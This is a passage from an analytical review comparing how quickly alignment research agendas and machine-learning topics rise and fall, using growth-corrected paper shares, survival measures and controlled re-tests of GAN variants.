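# Does alignment research change direction like machine learning does? Research fashions as a baseline

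## What is being compared, and how turnover can be measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its topics change quickly, and a method can draw hundreds of papers within a few years and then lose most of its following, sometimes because it failed and sometimes because researchers moved on. Alignment research is a smaller neighbouring field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to keep them under control as they grow more capable. Its favoured approaches have also changed over time, and researchers have renamed or dropped some of them. If alignment approaches come and go in the same way as machine learning methods, it is not unusual for one to fall out of favour. If they disappear faster, or before anyone has tested them, then abandoned ideas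 may deserve a second look and popular ones less trust.

The border between the two fields is unclear. Most counts include alignment work under the wider label "AI safety". *How we define AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, explains that ETO wrote its own definition because no authoritative one exists. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers, and defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller also included robustness and explainability. Of the 1,882 papers they had labelled safety that Silva could match, only 27% were in Silva's safety class. About 97% of the safety papers that Silva confirmed appeared at ordinary machine-learning and language-processing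 conferences, so alignment is partly inside the field it is being compared with.

A topic is a subject or method under which one can count papers, such as diffusion models, a family of image generators. An agenda is a line of alignment research with a shared aim or method, usually spanning several papers and people. *Methodology*, a page accompanying the Shallow Review, a yearly list of technical safety work, says the common thread may be "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its examples range from the tightly organised Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic to "iterative alignment", which is enormous and has no leader. An agenda often depends on particular people and can end when they leave, while a topic needs only a label to persist.

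Turnover is the rate at which topics or agendas enter and leave active research. A topic or agenda exits when nobody actively pursues it any more under any name. The definition includes "under any name" because someone who searches only for the old name can mistake a renamed topic for one that has exited. For example, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built on a table of 323 dated events, has its last separate entry for reward modelling (training a model to predict which outputs people prefer) in 2017. Papers on it continued to 2025 under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method for training chatbots that grew out of it.

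### Reasoning from similar cases

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate what to expect in a new one. Someone planning a new kitchen can add up the hours for each task, or can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) formalises the second approach in three steps: choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The forecaster moves a best guess toward the class average and widens the margin of error toward the spread of the class. The class needs enough cases for meaningful statistics, but they must all resemble the new case.

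On resemblance, machine learning does fairly well as a class for alignment, since the two share conferences and study many of the same models. But alignment is far smaller, and a good deal of its output consists of blog posts. Many of its claims also concern systems more capable than any that exist, which makes them hard to settle with a benchmark. Four waves in machine learning supply the detailed cases:

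- Capsule networks are image-recognition systems whose groups of neurons record the position and orientation of an object's parts as well as their presence.
- Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, produce images by pitting a network that makes fakes against one that tries to spot them, and researchers proposed a great many variants of the basic recipe.
- Neural architecture search hands the layout of a network over to an algorithm instead of an engineer.
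- Defences against adversarial examples aim to protect a classifier from inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to fool it.

Four cases is a small sample. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), prepared for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, would call a comparison with four cases an analogy, which he describes as a reference class "with lower standards". The waves are also a selected sample. People remember them because they rose and then declined, so they cannot show how often topics decline. Estimating that rate would require counts across hundreds of topics, including unremarkable ones that lasted. The waves can still help explain why topics decline, because researchers have examined each one closely enough to establish why fewer papers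 appeared.

### Counts, shares and the effect of growth

The simplest measure of a topic is its absolute count, the number of papers on it in a year. In a fast-growing field nearly every count rises, which makes decline hard to see. The usual remedy is to use the topic's share, its papers divided by all papers in the field that year. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) uses shares for 1.5 million preprints because the total was doubling every six years.

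Shares can also mislead, because a topic's share falls whenever the field grows faster than the topic, even if no work has stopped. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) measured growth of 29.9% a year at five large AI conferences. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers at the start and grows at that rate, while one topic yields 100 papers every year. After three years the field publishes 1,000 × 1.299³, or about 2,192 papers, and the topic's share has dropped from 10% to 4.6%, which is 46% of its starting value. More generally, if the topic grows at a yearly rate h and the field at a rate g, then after t years the share is multiplied by ((1 + h) / (1 + g))^t. A topic in this field must therefore add 29.9% more papers every year to keep its share constant.

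For alignment the size of the effect depends on what one counts. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* arrives at 21% for full-time technical staff and 24% for organisations. Papers have multiplied much faster than people. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds 351 distinct safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, which works out at about 82% a year. Silva's stricter conference count went from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, slightly more than a doubling every year. A topic with constant output would fare as follows against each of these totals:

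| What the topic is a share of | Growth a year | Share left after three years | Years until the share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at five AI conferences, 2017–2025 | 29.9% | 46% | 2.6 |
| Technical AI safety staff | 21% | 56% | 3.6 |
| Distinct AI safety papers, 2021–2025 | 82% | 17% | 1.2 |
| AI safety papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 107% | 11% | 1.0 |

So comparing raw paper shares across the two fields would show faster turnover in alignment even if no agenda had ever closed. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, is an example. Silva reports that it fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and "almost disappeared". But those shares work out to 6 of 34 papers and about 8 of 1,282, so output was roughly flat, perhaps slightly up, while the field grew 38-fold. The base of six papers is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

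### Time to peak, half-life and survival

Two further measures describe how quickly a topic rises and falls. Time to peak is the time from a topic's first appearance to its highest share, and half-life is the time from that peak until its share halves. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed both for topics in papers upvoted by users of the AI platform Hugging Face, about 2–3% of the preprints on the repository arXiv. The median time to peak was eight months, and the median half-life was one month.

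That one-month figure probably exaggerates how quickly topics fade. Du and colleagues used monthly shares and included any topic with at least 15 papers and four active months, so a small topic that drops from three papers in its best month to one in the next counts as having halved. A topic's peak month is often high partly by chance, so the next month tends to be lower. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) describes a much slower pattern in physics, where topics spread within a few years and then take decades to decay. Some of that gap may be a real difference between the fields, but some of it comes from comparing monthly votes with a long publication record. Half-lives are comparable only when they are measured on the same kind of paper and over the same interval.

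Agendas seldom produce enough papers for such curves, so a more practical measure is survival, the fraction of a starting set that is still active after a given number of years. If 12 of the 20 agendas active in 2020 are still active in 2025, five-year survival is 60%. It is hard to decide when an agenda counts as dead. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) followed 28,504 subfields of biomedicine and recorded a collapse when a subfield's citations fell abruptly over two years. It found that 4,480 subfields collapsed when the cut-off was the worst 0.5% of all such changes, and 918 when it was the worst 0.1%.

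Lists of agendas are also hard to match from year to year. The Shallow Review keeps a "Graveyard" for agendas its editors know to be inactive, but they also split and merge entries, and *Methodology* describes the resulting scheme as specific to its year. If the editors merged one agenda into another, it would seem to have ended to someone comparing only the names.

### Five reasons for decline

Echo training is a hypothetical method in which a chatbot learns to restate each question before answering it. If the yearly count of papers on it fell from 40 to zero, at least five different histories could explain the drop.

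- Researchers *refuted* it: a team reran the experiments, gave the rival methods as much tuning as echo training had enjoyed, and the gain disappeared.
- Another method *superseded* it: the gain was real, but a cheaper technique delivered twice as much.
- A larger topic *absorbed* it: every company now includes the restating step in ordinary chatbot training, and papers that improve on it no longer use the name.
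- Its backers *orphaned* it: the professor who led the work took a job elsewhere, the grant ran out, and nobody took over.
- Its researchers *solved* it: they proved exactly how much accuracy restating can add, and the question was closed.

In absorption, only the label declines. The work continues, so there is no exit in the strict sense. Orphaning differs from the other kinds of decline in another way, because nobody learns from it whether the idea was any good.

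Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. Kang and colleagues describe a stark example of refutation in research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. Outside groups could not replicate the results of the cardiologist Piero Anversa's team, and more than 30 papers were eventually withdrawn. The collapse also hurt people who had studied heart regeneration with sounder methods, so even a justified refutation can damage good work. Agent foundations is harder to classify. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes its decline to donors losing interest once large neural networks became dominant, and to its oldest home, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turning from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. One could call the field superseded or orphaned. Nobody solved its problems, and by Silva's count a few people were still publishing on it.

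The reason for turnover matters as much as its speed. A field that promptly tests its claims and drops the ones that fail will have high turnover and know more every year, while a field that keeps a topic going because its senior members made their names on it will have low turnover and may learn very little. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) shows how little can be inferred from the speed of turnover alone. Its baseline is a model in which each new author copies a keyword from a randomly chosen predecessor, except for a small fraction who coin a new one. No keyword is better than any other, yet the list of the most popular ones keeps changing indefinitely. Among papers citing four influential works, the top five keywords kept turning over in the two social-science literatures, as they would under random copying, but settled down in the two from physics.

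Slow decline does not prove careful judgement either. In more than 80% of the collapsed subfields in Kang and colleagues' data, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse. Some of those grants may have funded worthwhile repair work, but inertia would explain the pattern at least as well.

### Faster, slower or for different reasons

The natural starting assumption is that research directions in alignment survive at similar rates to those in the rest of machine learning and are abandoned for a similar mix of reasons. Three hypotheses depart from this assumption.

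One possibility is that alignment turns over faster than machine learning, because it is a small field that depends heavily on a few organisations and funders. Kang and colleagues found that biomedical subfields whose ideas had spread little among separate groups of scientists had 74% higher odds of sudden collapse than those whose ideas had spread widely (comparing one standard deviation below the average with one above). Applying this to alignment is a guess. If it is right, a smaller share of alignment agendas than of machine-learning topics should survive an equal number of years, even after correcting for growth, and agendas should tend to end around the time a team or donor leaves.

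The opposite hypothesis is that alignment turns over more slowly than machine learning. Its central problems have persisted, and without an agreed benchmark, there may never be a result that discredits a weak agenda. This hypothesis predicts higher survival, with many agendas continuing for years on a handful of papers and very few being refuted.

The remaining possibility is that agendas in the two fields end for different reasons. Machine-learning topics would mostly end because re-tests failed or better methods appeared, while alignment agendas would more often lose their researchers or continue under another name. This could be true even if survival were identical in the two fields, so settling it requires case histories and testimony from the people who left, not just paper counts.

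## Paper counts: how machine-learning topics rise and fall

Judging whether alignment research changes topics unusually fast requires knowing how fast machine-learning topics normally change, and the most plentiful evidence on that comes from counting papers. Khanbayov and Kurban analyzed 80,814 main-track papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning in general, ACL for language and CVPR for computer vision. A program extracted key phrases from titles and author keywords, and the researchers merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model". The conferences published 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, about eight times as many.

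The measured size of a topic depends heavily on which keywords are counted. In 2025, 1,296 papers had the label "large language models", but 3,720 had some keyword containing "language model". Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had about 595 papers under its own label and 1,202 when variants such as deep and multi-agent reinforcement learning were included. A topic's size in a single year is therefore a weak basis for comparison, and changes over time under a fixed label are more reliable.

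### Surges and steady growth

Khanbayov and Kurban's main finding is that many topics stay marginal for years and then take off at several conferences within one to three years. Language models are the most pronounced case, and diffusion models rose about as abruptly, from almost no papers before 2021. The shares in brackets are Khanbayov and Kurban's counts divided by the conferences' yearly totals. The last row is mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a trained network, which is also a major line of alignment research.

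| Papers at the five conferences | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Keyword containing "language model" | under 340 (under 3.9%) | 944 (7.8%) | not given | 3,720 (18.8%) |
| Diffusion models | 128 (1.5%) | 757 (6.2%) | 1,696 (11.8%) | 2,101 (10.6%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | not given | 13 (0.1%) | 27 (0.2%) | 100 (0.5%) |

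The number of diffusion model papers reached a new high in 2025, up 24% from 2024. But the conferences grew by 38%, so the topic's share of papers fell. A one-year drop could easily reverse. Still, this is probably what a topic's peak looks like in a field growing this fast, and raw counts alone would not show it.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew every year, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, with no sudden jump. Khanbayov and Kurban describe this as steady compounding growth, but most of it reflects the growth of the conferences. Reinforcement learning papers increased 8.7-fold while all papers increased 8.1-fold, so the topic's share of papers rose from 5.6% to 6.1%.

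Although reinforcement learning's share held steady, its leading method changed in under a year. Du and colleagues tracked keywords in the reinforcement-learning papers that Hugging Face users upvoted. In mid-2024, about a quarter of them mentioned RLHF, the method of training chatbots on human preferences. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to one question and rewards those that beat the group's average. A comparison with alignment has to use topics of similar size. An alignment agenda that a few teams pursue is closer in size to GRPO than to reinforcement learning as a whole, so one should expect it to be less stable than the whole field.

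### Peaks and plateaus

Neural machine translation was once the leading topic at ACL, where it peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. ACL grew from 1,448 papers in 2019 to 4,547 in 2025, so translation's share fell from 4.4% to at most 1.4%. The label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, but Khanbayov and Kurban say that the broader label for large language models subsumed it, so the work continued under the new label.

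Neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a three-dimensional scene by training a network on photographs of it, peaked at CVPR in 2023 with 31 papers. A rival technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene out of soft-edged blobs, appeared there in 2024 and had about 38 papers in 2025. Yearly counts cannot show whether Gaussian splatting caused the decline in radiance-field papers, although the timing fits. Khanbayov and Kurban link the decline to Gaussian splatting in one passage and to diffusion models in another. Counts also cannot explain why generative adversarial networks or architecture search lost ground, and finding out would take controlled re-tests.

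Other topics grew quickly until 2022 and then seemed to level off. Over the next three years, the total number of papers at the five conferences grew 2.3-fold. In that period, the highest count for federated learning, which trains one model across many devices without pooling their data, was 2.5 times its 2022 count. For contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar examples close together, it was 2.1 times. Khanbayov and Kurban describe both topics as having plateaued, but if those maxima came in 2025, both roughly kept pace with the field. The highest count for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of live trials, was 1.6 times its 2022 count. On the same assumption, its share of papers fell by about 30% even though its count rose.

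A corpus built in a different way supports that last result. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per year from each of three fields (language, vision and machine learning), which removes most of the effect of growth. It divided the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. The ratio was 2.39 for a cluster centred on large language models and 0.65 for one on offline reinforcement learning. The paper interprets ratios below one as falling absolute counts, but in a sample of roughly fixed size they show a falling share. Its highest ratio, 2.70 for diffusion, is less certain because vision papers join the corpus only in the 2019–2021 period, and there may be few of them at the start of it.

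The largest of these corpora is also the hardest to use. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics. They report flat or declining output on machine translation and on graph neural networks (networks for data made of linked items), and the steepest growth in safety and robustness. Two gaps in their data weaken these trends:

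- Their 2025 collection is incomplete, with 18,145 papers against 20,944 in 2023. Because they measure growth from 2023 to 2025, a topic with a constant share would seem to shrink by about 7% a year.
- For 2020 they have only 264 papers from a group of conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,665 at those three alone, so many of the curves start too low.

The evidence for machine translation's decline holds up despite these problems, since the ACL counts show it independently. The trend for graph neural networks is less clear. Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in papers on them, while Muntakim and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 for a cluster on learning from graphs. A rising count with a slightly falling share would fit all three studies.

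### Can anyone see a surge coming?

If surges follow a recognisable pattern, the start of one might be visible in the counts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with four criteria. A topic gets a flag if it meets all of them:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It has appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
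- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The thresholds were fixed using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. Those topics were then checked to see which had reached three times their 2022 paper count by 2025.

| | Tripled by 2025 | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. Picking topics at random would have been right 13.5% of the time, so the flag doubles the chance of a correct guess. In all, 30 topics tripled, which gives the flag a recall of 63%. One of the 11 it missed was interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to count as new.

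Even this modest success may be somewhat overstated. Khanbayov and Kurban derived their criteria from five past surges, among them large language models and Gaussian splatting, which took off in 2023 or later. They set the thresholds using early data, but they chose what to measure by drawing on the outcomes that the test was supposed to predict. The test also depends on the field's growth, although they say that defining a surge as a tripling makes it independent. The average topic more than doubled, so a topic needed to raise its share by only about a third to qualify. In a slower-growing field, the same increase in share would have fallen short.

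The test also provides little information about decline. Of the 223 topics, 193 did not triple, but these include topics that kept pace with the field, topics that slowly lost share and perhaps some that vanished. None of these studies followed a fixed set of topics to count how many vanished, which would be the most useful figure to compare with alignment's.

### Testing the one-month half-life

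Du and colleagues come closest to measuring decline. They found that topics took a median of eight months to peak and one month to halve, and concluded that topics "peak slowly but fade fast". Their data cover 13,388 papers from May 2023 to April 2026, and one can calculate how much of this pattern would appear if no topic ever changed in popularity.

If a topic draws a constant average of two papers a month, each arriving independently, and the total number of papers across all topics stays constant, the topic's monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. The probability of exactly k papers in a month is then e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. Over two years, the best month will typically have about five papers. The topic counts as having halved if the next month has two or fewer, which has a probability of e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2), or 68%. A topic with constant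 popularity would therefore usually have a measured half-life of one month.

The effect weakens as topics get larger, because random variation is then smaller relative to the average:

| Average papers a month | Typical best month in two years | Chance that the next month is at half that level or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 68% |
| 5 | 10 | 62% |
| 10 | 16 | 33% |
| 20 | 29 | 10% |

So the result depends on how big the topics were. Each paper had about three labels, spread over 6,673 topics, an average of six papers per topic, so most topics that passed the 15-paper minimum were probably small. Chance alone could therefore produce the one-month median, but it could not halve the number of papers on a topic such as large language models, which averaged around 50 a month.

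The time to peak has a similar weakness. If a topic's popularity never changed, its peak month would be equally likely to fall anywhere in its history, so topics with 16 months of history would show a median time to peak of about eight months. Du and colleagues also list topics that lasted longer, including instruction tuning (training a model to follow written requests), with a half-life of seven months, and efficient inference, with four. They suggest that these topics lasted because they were useful in practice. That may be right, but a larger number of papers would also produce a longer half-life.

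In monthly data on small topics, a real collapse looks the same as an ordinary quiet month, so none of this shows that topics fade slowly. The yearly conference counts are steadier, and in those counts diffusion models lost about a tenth of their share in the year after their highest point so far.

### Is the field narrowing?

The two studies also disagree about whether research is concentrating on fewer subjects. Khanbayov and Kurban see consolidation, most clearly at ACL, where the top five topics take a growing share of papers while older tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, have stalled or declined. Du and colleagues see the field continuing to diversify. They measure diversity by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is each topic's share of a month's labels. Entropy stays around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 (2^7.9) equally common topics.

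Much of the disagreement comes from the labels. Du and colleagues had a language model write free-form labels for each paper, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" count as two topics in the raw data. When they merge such variants into broad groups, the five largest cover 56% of all papers, which looks like consolidation. Entropy also tends to rise with the number of papers, even if the field has not changed, because a larger sample contains more rare labels. The monthly intake grew from 259 papers to a peak of 923, so flat entropy is compatible with some narrowing.

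The trend also depends on which conference is measured. In *Topic Space Trajectories*, Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2020) sorted the abstracts of about 61,000 papers from 32 conferences and journals into 22 topics and measured the diversity of each outlet over time. Several outlets, including NeurIPS, broadened at first and later narrowed, while the average diversity across all outlets stayed almost constant. They suggest that conferences multiplied and each one specialised. ACL could therefore be consolidating even if the field as a whole is not, and Khanbayov and Kurban themselves note that there were still many papers on older topics at NeurIPS.

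Mechanistic interpretability is one of the topics that Khanbayov and Kurban expect to surge, perhaps to 300–500 papers a year by 2027, while Du and colleagues place it on a stable "plateau", their residual category for topics that fit none of the other descriptions. A small topic can grow very fast without meeting their rule for a strong rise, which requires a gain of 0.1 percentage points of share every month. At the five conferences, mechanistic interpretability nearly tripled its share from 2024 to 2025, but gained less than 0.03 points a month.

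Du and colleagues also label a topic "peak" if it is still close to a recent best month, but mechanistic interpretability did not meet that criterion either. Perhaps their readers, who see papers before a conference accepts them, were most enthusiastic earlier. If so, both verdicts could be right about different stages of the same wave of interest. Even 300 papers would be a tripling, and the early-warning test's 27% precision suggests the forecast has roughly a one-in-four chance of coming true.

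### How neural networks came back

A nine-year record is too short to show whether declining topics ever return. NeurIPS began in 1987 as a conference on neural networks, the layered systems behind almost all current AI, and its archive contains the best-known example of a topic that did. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed its papers up to 2019 in *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus*. One language model wrote 20 multiple-choice questions about how a paper treats neural networks and Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty as probabilities and update them with new data. Another model answered them for each selected paper, and a statistical procedure grouped the answers into five typical outlooks.

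A non-Bayesian neural-network outlook dominated the early years but was out of favour from about 1999 to 2013. A Bayesian outlook dominated from 2006 to 2015. From around 2015, neural networks became more popular again and Bayesian methods less so. Bai and colleagues chose this question because the history was already familiar and they wanted to see whether their method would recover it, so the result is weaker evidence than a pattern found without looking for it. Two of their five outlooks also scored poorly for coherence, and the exact years are best read as approximate.

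Schaefermeier and colleagues found the same rise, fall and return from abstracts alone. Neural networks lost share from the mid-1990s as support vector machines spread. Support vector machines are classifiers that separate two groups of examples by the widest possible margin, and they took less computation to train. NeurIPS papers turned back toward neural networks around 2010, somewhat earlier than Bai and colleagues' dates, probably because a change in direction is visible before a new majority is. The analysis split neural networks into two topics, one on the design of layered networks and one on biological neurons and their firing. Only the network-design topic recovered.

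In 2005, an observer could reasonably have concluded that neural networks had been superseded. Schaefermeier and colleagues attribute their revival to faster training on graphics processors, better components and large wins on image benchmarks. By Bai and colleagues' dates, the slump lasted about 14 years, longer than the whole period that Khanbayov and Kurban cover. Some topics that look finished in Khanbayov and Kurban's data may therefore only be dormant, as may some alignment agendas that lost their following in the past decade.

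### When the total itself changes

A topic's share also depends on which outlets a study counts. In Schaefermeier and colleagues' data, the share of work on planning and logical reasoning used to swing up and down every other year. This was because IJCAI, a large conference with many such papers, met only in odd-numbered years, not because interest in planning was oscillating.

This problem is now bigger for preprints. Monthly submissions to the repository arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to its staff in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). The total in Singh and colleagues' data took six years to double. At the new rate, a topic with constant output loses half its share of submissions in two years. Moderators also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope", which they connected with AI. If researchers now split a result that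 once filled one paper into three, the topic's count triples without any extra research. The effect probably differs across topics, because quick papers are much easier to produce in some than in others.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv responded by limiting each person to two new submissions per month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as *Times Higher Education* reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The cap can nevertheless distort the count for a particular topic. A researcher with five papers ready must hold three back or have co-authors submit them, and any held back are counted in later months. This will barely affect the count for a topic that many people work on. But if a topic depends on a few prolific authors, as many alignment agendas do, its count could dip in October 2026 even if interest has not changed.

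Another rule change at arXiv makes counts of computer science preprints harder to compare over time. arXiv's moderators used to accept review articles and position papers at their discretion, but The Decoder reports that they have tightened this practice and now rely on peer review as the outside check on quality. The change doesn't affect ordinary research papers, but a topic whose literature consists largely of surveys and arguments could lose preprints without losing researchers. Counts of accepted conference papers avoid both rule changes, although they leave out workshop papers, where new topics often first appear, and alignment's many blog posts.

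## Controlled re-tests of generative adversarial networks and architecture search

The evidence on generative adversarial networks (GANs) and neural architecture search goes beyond paper counts, because several teams ran controlled re-tests that compared published methods under equal conditions. They found that tuning and hand-made design choices explained much of the progress that researchers had credited to new algorithms.

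### The game between two networks

A GAN consists of a generator, G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), and a discriminator, D, which takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Iglesias, Talavera and Díaz-Álvarez (2022), in *A survey on GANs for computer vision*, give the objective that the two networks share:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

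Here x is a real image, and E means the average over many examples. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize this quantity, which is large when D(x) is close to 1 and D(G(z)) is close to 0. It adjusts the generator to minimize the same quantity, which is small when the discriminator classifies fakes as real. At the ideal end point, neither network can improve unless the other changes.

Real training runs often don't reach that end point. A discriminator that is too accurate gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. Suppose it gives a fake a probability D = 0.01 of being real. The generator learns from the slope of its loss, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before it is converted into a probability) has size D, or 0.01. The inventors of GANs therefore also proposed a "non-saturating" loss, −log D(G(z)), whose slope has size 1 − D, or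 0.99.

Another common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image, however varied its random input. Small changes in one network can also cause large changes in the other. Because the two networks have opposite goals, neither loss falls steadily, so a researcher can't tell from the loss when to stop training.

These problems prompted a long series of variants. Iglesias and colleagues reviewed 33 of them, of which 21 changed the architecture and 12 changed the loss. Five of the best-known loss variants worked as follows:

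- WGAN lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability, and uses the result to estimate a distance between the real and generated images. It limits the size of the discriminator's weights so that the output changes smoothly.
- WGAN GP replaces that limit with a penalty on slopes that are too steep or too shallow.
- DRAGAN adds a similar penalty to the non-saturating loss, close to the real images.
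- LSGAN replaces the logarithms with squared errors.
- BEGAN uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, as the discriminator, and compares how well it reconstructs real and fake images.

### Seven variants with equal tuning

Each variant came with results that seemed to show an improvement. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain tested whether the improvements remained when every method got the same resources. They compared these five variants and the two original losses on four standard sets of small images, which show handwritten digits, clothing, ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces. All the methods used the same network architecture except BEGAN, which needs an autoencoder.

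Tuning was the most important thing to equalise, because a GAN's results depend heavily on settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate. Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings for each method on each collection, drawn from wide ranges. They then retrained each method with its best combination 50 times, from different random starting weights. A second experiment allowed only 50 combinations, from narrower ranges that had worked well on the clothing images. Repeating the whole study would take one graphics processor about 6.85 years.

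Unequal tuning can bias a comparison between methods. Suppose 5% of settings work well for any method. A team that tries ten settings has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding a good one, while a team that tries 100 has a 99.4% chance. If inventors try 100 settings for their own method and ten for the older one, their method will usually look better even if the two are equally good.

Lucic and colleagues scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. FID then compares the average μ and the spread Σ of those numbers for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

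FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and a generator that makes only one convincing kind of image scores badly because the spread of its images is wrong. Even two samples of real images score above zero against each other, as the last row of the table shows.

| Best FID after equal tuning | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
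|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| Real images | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the methods could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. The ranking still depended on the images, with WGAN GP the best of the seven on faces and the worst on digits.

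But the conclusion is somewhat stronger than the table supports. WGAN scored at least slightly better than the non-saturating loss on all four image collections. Its lead was 5 points on clothing and nearly 14 on faces, three to four times the typical variation between training runs. However, the settings that suited WGAN on clothing carried over less well to other images, so someone with little computing power might still prefer the older loss. The study shows most clearly that a single best score, reported without the amount of tuning used to reach it, is weak evidence of which method is better.

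It also tested only small images and one fairly modest architecture, and Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that larger networks might reveal larger differences. Much the same group then studied techniques for stabilising training in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018). Fair comparison was still a problem more than four years after the first re-test, when *StudioGAN* (2022) introduced common software for 30 existing GANs and listed practices that lead to unfair evaluations.

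### Diffusion models overtake GANs

By then, diffusion models had appeared as a rival to generative adversarial networks. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. Its training has a fixed target, since the network only has to predict the noise added to a known image, and there is no second network to keep in balance.

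In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) of OpenAI guessed that GANs still made better pictures because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because GANs could give up some variety in exchange for quality. They therefore improved the architecture of their diffusion model and added classifier guidance, which shifts each noise-removal step towards images that a classifier would assign to the desired category. They compared the result with BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, on the large ImageNet dataset. Recall in the table measures variety as the fraction of real images that the generator's range of outputs covers.

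| ImageNet image size | FID, BigGAN-deep | FID, guided diffusion | Recall, BigGAN-deep | Recall, guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 2.97 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 7.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

At the middle size, the diffusion model needed guidance to beat the GAN. Without it, the diffusion model scored 10.94, clearly worse than the GAN. The comparison was more careful than most, because Dhariwal and Nichol scored both models with the same code and the same reference images where they could.

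GANs remained much faster, since they produce an image in a single pass through the network. The diffusion models' scores above took 250 passes, although 25 were enough to match or beat BigGAN-deep at all three image sizes. GANs could also do as well with smaller networks. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), a GAN with 166 million parameters did about as well as a diffusion model with 675 million. Based only on image quality for a given amount of computing, the case for switching to diffusion models was mixed, but they also covered more of the variety in the data, trained more predictably and were easier to scale up.

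### What survives of GANs

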